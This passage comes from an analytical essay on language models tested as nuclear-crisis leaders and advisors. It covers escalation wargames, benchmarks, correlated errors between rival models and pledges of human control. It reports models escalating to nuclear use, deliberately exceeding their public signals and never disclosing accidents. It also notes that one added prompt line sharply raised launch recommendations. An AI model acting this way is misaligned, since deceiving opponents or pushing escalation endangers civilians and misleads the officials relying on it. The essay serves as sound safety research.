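Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it comes within 50 points of the actual action, and 66 percent of Claude's did. This standard is generous at the lower end of the scale, where every conventional option from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war scores between 3 and 100. A forecast of a protest could count as accurate even if the opponent sent troops across the border.

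Rare large errors did more damage. In one game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear test or demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to attack cities, and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing or holding back just before GPT-5.2 launched an all-out attack, although accidents had made both attacks larger than the ones GPT-5.2 had chosen.

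GPT-5.2 escalated much further when time was running out. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of the six times it led a country without a deadline and in all eight times with one. An opponent that had learned to expect restraint from its past behavior was therefore most likely to misjudge it at the end, when a mistake would do the most harm.

The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one. Two of the four deadline scenarios also described the model's country or government as facing destruction. But GPT-5.2 escalated just as consistently in the other two, which concerned mineral deposits and a disputed territory, and it won all four of those games. The change therefore did not require a threat to national survival.

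### Accidents and mutual credibility

After an accident, the simulation told the affected model what had happened and prompted it to consider informing its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and GPT-5.2 cited one of Claude's accidents as evidence of a "consistent escalation bias".

This mistake was reasonable, because the opponent saw only an action that went beyond the public signal, and Claude often exceeded its signals on purpose. In the middle range of the scale, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The opponent might also not have believed a model that admitted to an accident. Still, an aid that drafts messages for a leader should at least suggest telling the other side about an accident, and these models did not suggest it.

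Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation instead of deterring it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from the three games in which a model played itself, and only one of them supports the claim. In that game, two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, went nuclear on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, which contradicts the claim. The two copies of Gemini found each other least credible and went nuclear on the first turn.

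### Asking for advice 380,000 times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested advice more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They told each model that it was an advisor and asked it to recommend one of several actions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences to some prompts. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

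In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

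The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The researchers caused some of this variation by shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that makes answers more random. A government could use a less random setting, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini, the most consistent model on these prompts, also recommended nuclear use most often.

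Inconsistent advice is easy to misuse. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an official who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Someone who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show colleagues only that answer.

How often models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they were advising, averaging 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which a quarter of the answers written for it in a small follow-up test mentioned. But an analyst who asked a model to play North Korea could not tell how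 much of the model's aggression came from good information about the country and how much from a stereotype.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a small test of newer models, found an even sharper difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The scenario did not involve nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether newer models would still escalate as the models in Payne's study did.

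Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

### One model, three very different results

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of escalation answers. In Payne's tournament, it escalated to nuclear use 9 of the 14 times it led a country. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it advised a nuclear launch in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of the test.

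Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use, which is half of Payne's figure.

The design of the tests probably explains much of the rest. Touchent presented the crisis as a board game in its final round, against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. The prompt described the leadership as expecting to win and did not mention civilians. Under these rules, a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, so recommending one was the correct move.

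Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. A side that was losing at the deadline gained nothing by staying peaceful, while an all-out nuclear attack could win the game before the victim replied. The rules counted mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. Threats against cities also had little effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. In Schelling's first-strike model, attacking would also be the better choice if peace were worth nothing and a surprise attack were worth something.

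Some of Payne's prompts also encouraged escalation. One said that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to pre-empt meant "certain destruction". Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of one game with this prompt. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, because other parts of its briefing said that the intelligence had significant gaps.

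League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that a change of objective could have the same effect. Their AI players managed a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

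Payne's best reply is that different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signals. The prompts and scoring therefore cannot fully explain the models' behavior. But a test with such strong incentives is a poor estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. It is better for showing which models escalate more easily, and under what conditions.

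Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that AI wargames should for now be used only to look for such weaknesses, and should not inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin warns that a language model acting as referee could cause escalation through its decisions about what happens after each move. Payne's fixed rules avoid that problem but build in their own incentives.

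### Is a simulated leader a good test of an advisor?

AI Frontiers objects that Payne's scenario is unrealistic because political leaders would not hand over a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but he told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Even if a leader considered the advice carefully, it could affect the decision by leaving out a compromise or making a nuclear threat look routine.

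Calling the model an advisor does not reliably make it cautious. Jensen and colleagues and Touchent both did this and got opposite results. A proper test would give the same model the same crisis under the same rules, and ask it to lead in one version and advise in the other. An advisor could also take steps that Payne's menu did not allow, such as asking for more information before recommending anything.

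The benchmark has a similar limitation. In a sample of escalation prompts, models that were allowed to reject all the listed options did so in 12 of 64 answers. Many of their alternatives combined or qualified the original options, for example by pairing diplomacy with pressure. A multiple-choice test can therefore make advice look more clear-cut than it would be in practice.

### Do the models escalate because of what they read?

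Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' training texts are a likely cause of this behavior. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats, commitment and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few weapons have gone off. In public, governments also tend to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are in private, because they want their threats to be credible. A model trained on public statements may therefore exaggerate how willing leaders are.

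In Touchent's study, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. However, five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so the explanation does not fit every model.

In a follow-up test, telling Claude to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When it was told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 percent. A government could test an aid thoroughly and then change its behaviour by adding one line about how to write the analysis.

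If training texts are the problem, developers could add more material on restraint and compromise, as Panda and Reddie suggest. But League and Dawson's results point to the objective given to the model as the cause, and a government would control that objective. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may have learned that nuclear threats are a normal way to pursue victory but may act on this only when told to win.

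### The missing human comparison

Payne's study cannot show that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, as a newspaper headline endorsed by AI Frontiers says, because no humans played his game. The models also can't be compared directly with real leaders, who have avoided nuclear war since 1945 but were not trying to win points for territory before a fixed deadline. People also behave differently in wargames than in real crises. League and Dawson note that wargames push players strongly towards action, and Panda and Reddie say that, at least anecdotally, wargames overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

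Jensen and colleagues have no human baseline either. They point out that experts can disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of people. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether agreement on 43 percent of prompts is low for this kind of question. Five human advisers might agree less often, but a leader who heard them disagree would know that the question was difficult, which a single answer from a model would not show.

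Panda and Reddie object more broadly that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what Washington or Moscow would do. It is a much weaker objection to using them to assess AI advisors, where the aim is to learn how the model behaves.

### What this means for the formal models

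These experiments are most relevant to q, the estimated chance that an opponent will yield. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, which would make q too high and encourage risky challenges, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. A government that used one of Payne's models to play its rival in a rehearsal might also conclude that q was close to zero, because the models never made a concession. So no single correction would work for every model.

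The inconsistency of the answers also matters, and random errors have a different effect from a steady bias. For example, in the earlier one-step model of brinkmanship with an accident risk of 4 percent, the average risk of war is 0.83 percent per dispute if state A knows q. If A instead trusts an aid that is equally likely to overstate or understate q by 0.2, the risk stays the same because the extra challenges and the missed ones cancel out. But A often challenges the wrong opponents, so its average gain per dispute falls from 0.021 to 0.002.

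Random errors become more dangerous when A has more reason to be cautious. At an accident risk of 4.5 percent, A would challenge only about one opponent in ten if it knew q. Errors towards caution can therefore prevent only a few challenges, while errors in the other direction add many. The average risk of war rises from 0.47 to 0.69 percent. An aid with no overall bias can thus make war more likely in disputes where a well-informed leader would usually hold back.

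The simulations provide almost no evidence about the other quantities. They do not measure how much an attacker would gain from a real first strike (h), how well a warning system would detect an attack (d) or how often it would cause a mistaken attack (b). Payne chose the accident rate himself, so his results are not evidence about the real accident risk (k).

The simulations also don't measure how often a human would follow the model's advice. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) proposes measuring the influence of AI through repeated wargames with human players, some with an AI decision aid and some without. Researchers could give half the players a model that often recommends nuclear threats and check whether those players make more threats than the others. If they did not, a hawkish model would matter much less than Payne's results suggest.

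## Errors that rival AI systems share

The worked example of the warning game assumed that A's false alarms were independent of B's. That assumption may fail if rivals use similar AI. Whether shared mistakes make war more or less likely depends largely on whether one side's mistake is enough to start it.

### Why rivals' systems might err together

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so systems trained on examples from the same sources tend to have the same gaps. Language models are the clearest case, because rival companies train them on much of the same public text. If that text exaggerates how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons, models on both sides may exaggerate it too.

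A state may also copy a rival's model by stealing it or by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model can inherit the old one's mistakes along with its abilities. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial reason why rivals may share a model. Users want one of the few most capable models, so AI agents on opposite sides of an interaction often already run on the same model family.

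Even unrelated systems can fail on the same event. In October 1979, a falling rocket body caused a false alarm on a US radar. During a crisis, two rivals' systems might each mistake a similar object for a missile from the other's submarine.

Rival missile-warning systems are less likely to share errors than language models that interpret an opponent's intentions. Each military would train its warning system on classified recordings from its own sensors, and the two sides watch different territory from different angles. If one side's system mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, those clouds may be out of view of the other side's satellites. Doctrine matters too, since a state that fears a disarming attack is likely to make its system more sensitive.

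### How often both err

Suppose each side's system errs with probability p. Give a system a score of 1 if it errs and 0 if it does not. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both err minus p². The correlation, c, is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), which is the variance of each score. Rearranging gives

chance that both err = p² + cp(1 − p)

The two systems' errors are independent if c is 0 and occur on exactly the same cases if c is 1. The chance that at least one system errs is 2p minus the chance that both err. The table gives the results when p is 1 percent.

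| Correlation (c) | Both err | Exactly one errs | At least one errs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.98% | 1.99% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 1.39% | 1.69% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 0.79% | 1.40% |
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Correlation does not change how often each system errs. It gathers the errors into fewer cases, and more of those cases involve both sides.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a version of the formula for systems with different error rates. If one system errs 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, both err in 0.5 percent of cases when their errors are independent. They can err together in at most 5 percent of cases, because the better system errs only that often.

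### When one mistake is enough

If a single mistake would start a war, correlation lowers the risk, from 1.99 percent when c is 0 to 1.40 percent when c is 0.6. A false alarm that leads one side to attack is such a mistake. In the earlier example where both sides have the warning aid, a correlation of 0.6 between their false-alarm attacks would cut the chance that at least one side attacks from 18.7 to 17.7 percent, provided neither changed its settings.

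If war requires mistakes by both sides, correlation between their errors makes war more likely. For instance, two leaders might each wrongly expect the other to back down, when either could have prevented a war by yielding. In this case, the same change in c raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.60 percent, about sixtyfold.

Many crises would fall in between. Let w₁ be the chance of war when one side's system errs and w₂ the chance when both do. Each additional joint error replaces two single ones, so correlation raises the risk of war if w₂ is more than twice w₁. If w₁ is 10 percent and w₂ is 50 percent, raising c from 0 to 0.6 nearly doubles the risk, from 0.20 to 0.38 percent. If w₁ is 50 percent and w₂ is 75 percent, the same increase in c lowers the risk from 1.00 to 0.85 percent.

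Correlation can also make a false alarm dangerous after one side has recognized it as false. Suppose A's officers establish that falling debris caused an alert. If the two systems' errors are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that B's system has made a mistake too. If c is 0.6, the chance is about 60 percent. If B's leaders would act on half of such alerts, A faces a 30 percent chance of attack. With a first-strike gain of 0.8, Schelling's threshold is 20 percent, so A would strike even though it knows its own alarm was false. A would do much better to call B and explain that the alert came from debris, but it would think to do so only if it suspected that B's system had made the same mistake.

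### The same advisor on both sides of Chicken

Chicken is the main case in which disaster requires a mistake by each side. Suppose holding firm is worth 1 if the other side yields and −19 if both hold firm, which is the disaster, while yielding is always worth 0. If side B holds firm with probability x, side A expects (1 − x) − 19x from holding firm and 0 from yielding. These are equal when x is 5 percent, so the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises and holds firm 5 percent of the time.

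Suppose each government holds firm in 5 percent of cases, and disaster follows when both do. If they decide independently, both hold firm in 5 percent of 5 percent of cases, which is 0.25 percent. If they follow advisors that always give the same recommendation, both hold firm in 5 percent of cases. The risk of disaster is then 20 times higher, although each government holds firm no more often than before.

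A leader who knew about the correlation would not follow such advice. If the advisor recommends holding firm, the chance that the rival is also holding firm is 5 percent plus 95 percent of c. Holding firm is then worth −19c, so any positive correlation makes yielding the better choice. The danger therefore arises when leaders do not realise that their advisors are alike, which may well happen because neither government can easily observe which model the other uses.

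### Why safe coordination needs opposite advice

Correlation can also make Chicken safe. Suppose a mediator whom both sides trust tosses a coin. On heads, the mediator privately tells A to hold firm and B to yield, and on tails the reverse. If A is told to hold firm, A knows that B has been told to yield, so obeying earns 1 instead of 0. If A is told to yield, A knows that B will hold firm, so obeying earns 0 instead of −19. The same is true for B, so neither side gains by disobeying. The game theorist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights are a familiar example. Each side gets 0.5 on average and they never collide, whereas in the mixed equilibrium each gets 0 on average and they sometimes collide.

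The mediator's advice works because the two sides always get opposite recommendations. Two identical advisors in mirrored positions cannot guarantee this, because they receive equivalent information and so either recommend the same thing or differ only by chance.

Real disputes, however, are rarely perfectly symmetric. Suppose two copies of a model both conclude that B is more resolute than A. The copy advising A recommends yielding and the copy advising B recommends holding firm, so the dispute ends peacefully. This happens even if A is actually more resolute, as long as both governments act on the same mistaken belief.

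A shared bias about opponents has the reverse effect. If both sides relied on a model that underestimates opponents' aggression, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's tournament, each would expect the other to yield. Rivals are therefore safer if their advisors share a wrong idea of which side is stronger than if both advisors underestimate the opponent.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses the term "coordinated divergence" for games that players win by choosing differently. With five options, two players who choose at random will differ 80 percent of the time, but two copies of an AI system that always prefers the same option will never differ.

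In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in single-round games against copies of themselves. Each copy knew that the other player ran the same model, but the two could not communicate. In a game that rewarded the players for choosing differently, copies of several of the smaller models made the same choice and scored close to the worst possible result. In Chicken, most of the smaller models got about what uncoordinated players would get. The two leading commercial models in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both games.

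Those results suggest that more capable models can partly solve the problem when they have information that they face a copy. But the scores measure the players' combined payoff, so success in Chicken may only mean that both copies yielded. Rival governments also probably would not have the information that their systems were facing copies.

### Can similar models read each other better?

Similarity might still reduce the risk of war if it helped each side's advisor predict the other's. *AI Arms and Influence* describes two different models misreading each other. Claude habitually and deliberately went further than it had publicly signaled, which GPT-5.2 attributed to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 projecting its own preference for consistency and restraint onto its opponent. The same assumption would have been much more accurate if GPT-5.2 had faced a copy of itself.

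Some evidence suggests that this holds more generally. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models are better at predicting the outputs of models that resemble them.

In theory, copies that know they are copies can do more than predict each other. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies that expect each other to reason identically should pick whichever common strategy is best for both. In the Chicken game above, if the copies randomise separately, each would hold firm 2.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and they would collide in 0.06 percent of cases.

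Actual models follow this reasoning unevenly. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. Six went from never cooperating at 0 percent similarity to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity and less often above that. In Chicken, the score mattered mostly when it was low. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, so a rival might be able to exploit them by falsely claiming to be similar.

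Other evidence suggests that a model has little special insight into a copy of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than the answers other models gave about themselves (0.35). The paper concludes that models have a general theory of how AI behaves, but not a specific theory of themselves.

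In Payne's one game between two copies of Claude, the copies were in different positions and acted differently at the decisive moment. One had been close to defeat and threatened to attack cities. On the same turn, the other made a much milder nuclear threat and lost the game.

Better prediction also doesn't prevent mistakes of fact. Two copies of the same system could predict each other perfectly and both mistake falling debris for a missile. Each would also need to predict the human leader on the other side, who may ignore the advice. The benefit of similarity is therefore limited to cases where the main uncertainty is what the other side's advisor will recommend, and it is much more reliable if both governments know that their advisors are alike.

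### How strongly models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

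Models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Two rivals that each obtained the best model available might therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes than two rivals with mediocre models, although they would make fewer mistakes overall.

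The 60 percent figure leaves out every question that only one model got wrong, so it is not a value for c. Two models could rarely fail on the same question and still always give the same wrong answer when they do. Agreement on the wrong answer still matters, because if one side's advisor wrongly recommends holding firm and the other's wrongly recommends yielding, there is no collision.

Several studies from 2026 measure the correlation between models' errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven American, French and Chinese companies to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Errors were positively correlated for every pair of models, including the American–Chinese pairs. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and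 averaged 0.39.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models judging the quality of AI-written answers. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and mostly read those judgments from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The correlation was 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59.

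The table shows what these correlations would imply for two systems that each err 1 percent of the time.

| Source | Correlation between different models | Both would err |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 0.25% |
| Gorbett and colleagues (different families) | 0.26 | 0.27% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 0.40% |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 0.59% |

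These are rough translations. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same for a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time. The study of numerical estimates measured the size of errors as well as whether they occurred. According to that study, mistakes in the answer key would also make models look as if they shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues conclude that choosing models from different families hardly helps. Two models from different families both accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for two models from the same family. But the models they tested erred so often that about half of the joint errors would have happened by chance. When errors are rare, nearly all joint errors come from correlation. At a 1 percent error rate, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce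 joint errors by about 27 percent, so using different families would help considerably more in an accurate warning system than it did in their test.

### Why a vote among models adds little

A government might try to protect itself by consulting several models and acting only if they agree. Disaster would then require the models to err together, so correlated errors weaken the protection. If the average correlation between errors is c, n models are equivalent to about n/[1 + (n − 1)c] independent ones. By this formula, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

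In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer often won the vote.

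Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions from GPT-4.1, an older model. On questions where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

Correlated errors could greatly affect a warning decision. In calm times, an alert from the earlier aid, which gives one false alert in 10,000 watches, has about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a second, equally accurate aid also gives an alert, and the two aids' false alerts are independent, the chance of a real attack rises to 99 percent. If their false alerts have a correlation of 0.39, it rises only to about 2.5 percent. An official who wrongly assumed independence would be nearly certain of an attack when the alerts were probably false.

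### What nuclear tests can and cannot add

Models seem to vary more in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. It tested eight models, and 27 of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly in how often they chose each response to escalation scenarios. A model's nationality did not reliably predict these differences. DeepSeek and GLM, both Chinese, were the most alike, but ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended nuclear options least often of all. Only 10 pairs differed on arms control, and none differed on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, which almost every answer opposed.

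These differences in tendency do not show that the models' errors are independent. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot be used to identify a model's errors. Suppose one warning aid gives false alarms in 1 percent of cases and another gives them in 2 percent, including every case in which the first does. Their tendencies clearly differ, but the correlation between their errors is 0.70. Conversely, two models could each recommend a nuclear threat in 10 percent of scenarios but never in the same scenario.

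The benchmark results suggest that two governments using the same model would sometimes receive different advice, because the answers varied with the country advised and from one run to the next. But neither kind of variation ensures that the two sides receive opposite advice, as the game of Chicken requires, because a model can still recommend a threat to both.

No published test appears to measure shared errors on missile-warning data. *Out of the Loop Again* sets out the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but that argument is about a single system's accuracy and is not a test. Studies of language models answering questions are also weak evidence about software that classifies infrared signals.

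A government could test two of its own suppliers' systems on recordings of harmless events. If each system gave a false alarm in 1 percent of cases, 1,000 recordings would produce about six joint errors at a correlation of 0.6, and probably none if the errors were independent. If each gave a false alarm in only one case in 10,000, the government would need 100,000 recordings to produce the same six. Neither test would measure how far the government's errors overlap with its rival's, because that would require the rival's software and sensor data.

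## Agreements and design rules that could reduce the risk

Governments have responded to AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that a human will make the final decision. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have all done so in some form, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not made such a statement.

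### What governments have promised

The promises differ in how much they cover. The table uses wording collected in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

| Statement | What humans are to control |
| --- | --- |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
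| US Congress, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions |
| Russia, May 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgment playing "a decisive role" |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His remarks, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The 2024 statement is therefore still the clearer US–Chinese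 commitment on nuclear use.

The 2024 US law makes it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decision. That requirement applies after the president has decided. Kimball considers national policies too easy to change and wants enforceable prohibitions.

In its December 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies for achieving this. It also expressed concern that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have. Such resolutions do not bind governments. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's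 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus* (2026). These votes don't prove that the states oppose human control, because some may have objected more to the resolution's statement that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. But the states also showed little interest in outside scrutiny a year later. All nine boycotted a conference where, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

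### Why the final decision is too late a place to start

A pledge of human control rules out an automated launch system. In the earlier game with hawkish advisors, it rules out the case where g, the chance that the advice takes effect, is 100 percent. It does not change the quality of the warning (d and b), the estimate that a rival will yield (q) or the gain from a first strike (h), so a president could keep the pledge and still start a war because of a false alert.

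A requirement to keep a human in the loop does not specify how carefully that person must check alerts, so an officer who confirms every alert without question would still satisfy it.

The broader American wording, which includes "informing" decisions, does not resolve the problem. In the earlier example of the mislabelled trucks, people handled the report at every step, yet the president's advisers did not know that it relied on software. NTI argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they have to. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, said that AI is entering so many areas that it is hard to tell when humans lose control (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

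The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. In July, Kimball had proposed that AI that supports early warning be physically disconnected from launch authority, and that governments not use AI to select nuclear targets before or during a war. Kimball also proposed that governments report regularly to an international group of experts on the AI tools in their nuclear command systems.

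Disconnecting the software would remove any part of the attack probability (P) that comes from a malfunction firing weapons without an order. It would not reduce b when a mistaken human gives the order. A ban on AI target selection would stop software from narrowing a president's choices, but it could also leave staff unable to draft a limited response quickly, with only large prepared ones to offer.

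Neither rule deals with the trucks. To address them, a government could require every assessment that reaches a leader to list any software used to produce it, the evidence the software used and how often the software has been wrong. This would mainly change how much people defer to the software, and it could backfire if they then dismissed a correct report that an alarm was false.

### Looking for failures before a crisis

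NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Reviewers have been able to assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test a technology adequately before anyone relies on it. NTI warns that AI may invalidate both assumptions.

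A review can lower b and the accident risk (k) but does not affect h. A government can order one without a rival's consent. To be useful for AI, the review would have to follow individual reports from the sensor to the president, including those that pass through conventional headquarters. Reviewers would also have to test warning aids at the sensitivity officers would choose in a crisis, which may be higher than the peacetime setting. Shanahan cautions that no current simulation can capture the whole command system during a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

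If a review finds that the risk of war is higher than leaders believed, telling them may matter as much as fixing the faults, and could be the most valuable result of the review. In the one-step model of brinkmanship, if k is really 4 percent but leaders believe it is 3 percent, they challenge in 41 percent of disputes, and the average risk of war is 1.65 percent per dispute. A review that reveals the true figure cuts this risk to 0.83 percent, because leaders challenge half as often. Making the forces safer afterwards could undo part of this gain if it encouraged leaders to challenge more often.

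### Buying time with forces instead of software

Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Leaders who have ruled out launching before warheads land can wait to see whether an alert is true, so b falls sharply regardless of how good the software is.

They also give up the benefit of responding in time. In Schelling's warning model, this amounts to setting the detection rate d to zero, so two identical rivals prefer to wait only while P is below 1 − h, instead of 1 − h(1 − d). Suppose d was 0.9. If both sides have well-hidden forces and h is only 0.1, the threshold falls from 99 to 90 percent, which hardly matters. If h is 0.8, the threshold falls from 92 to 20 percent, and a deep crisis could push P above that.

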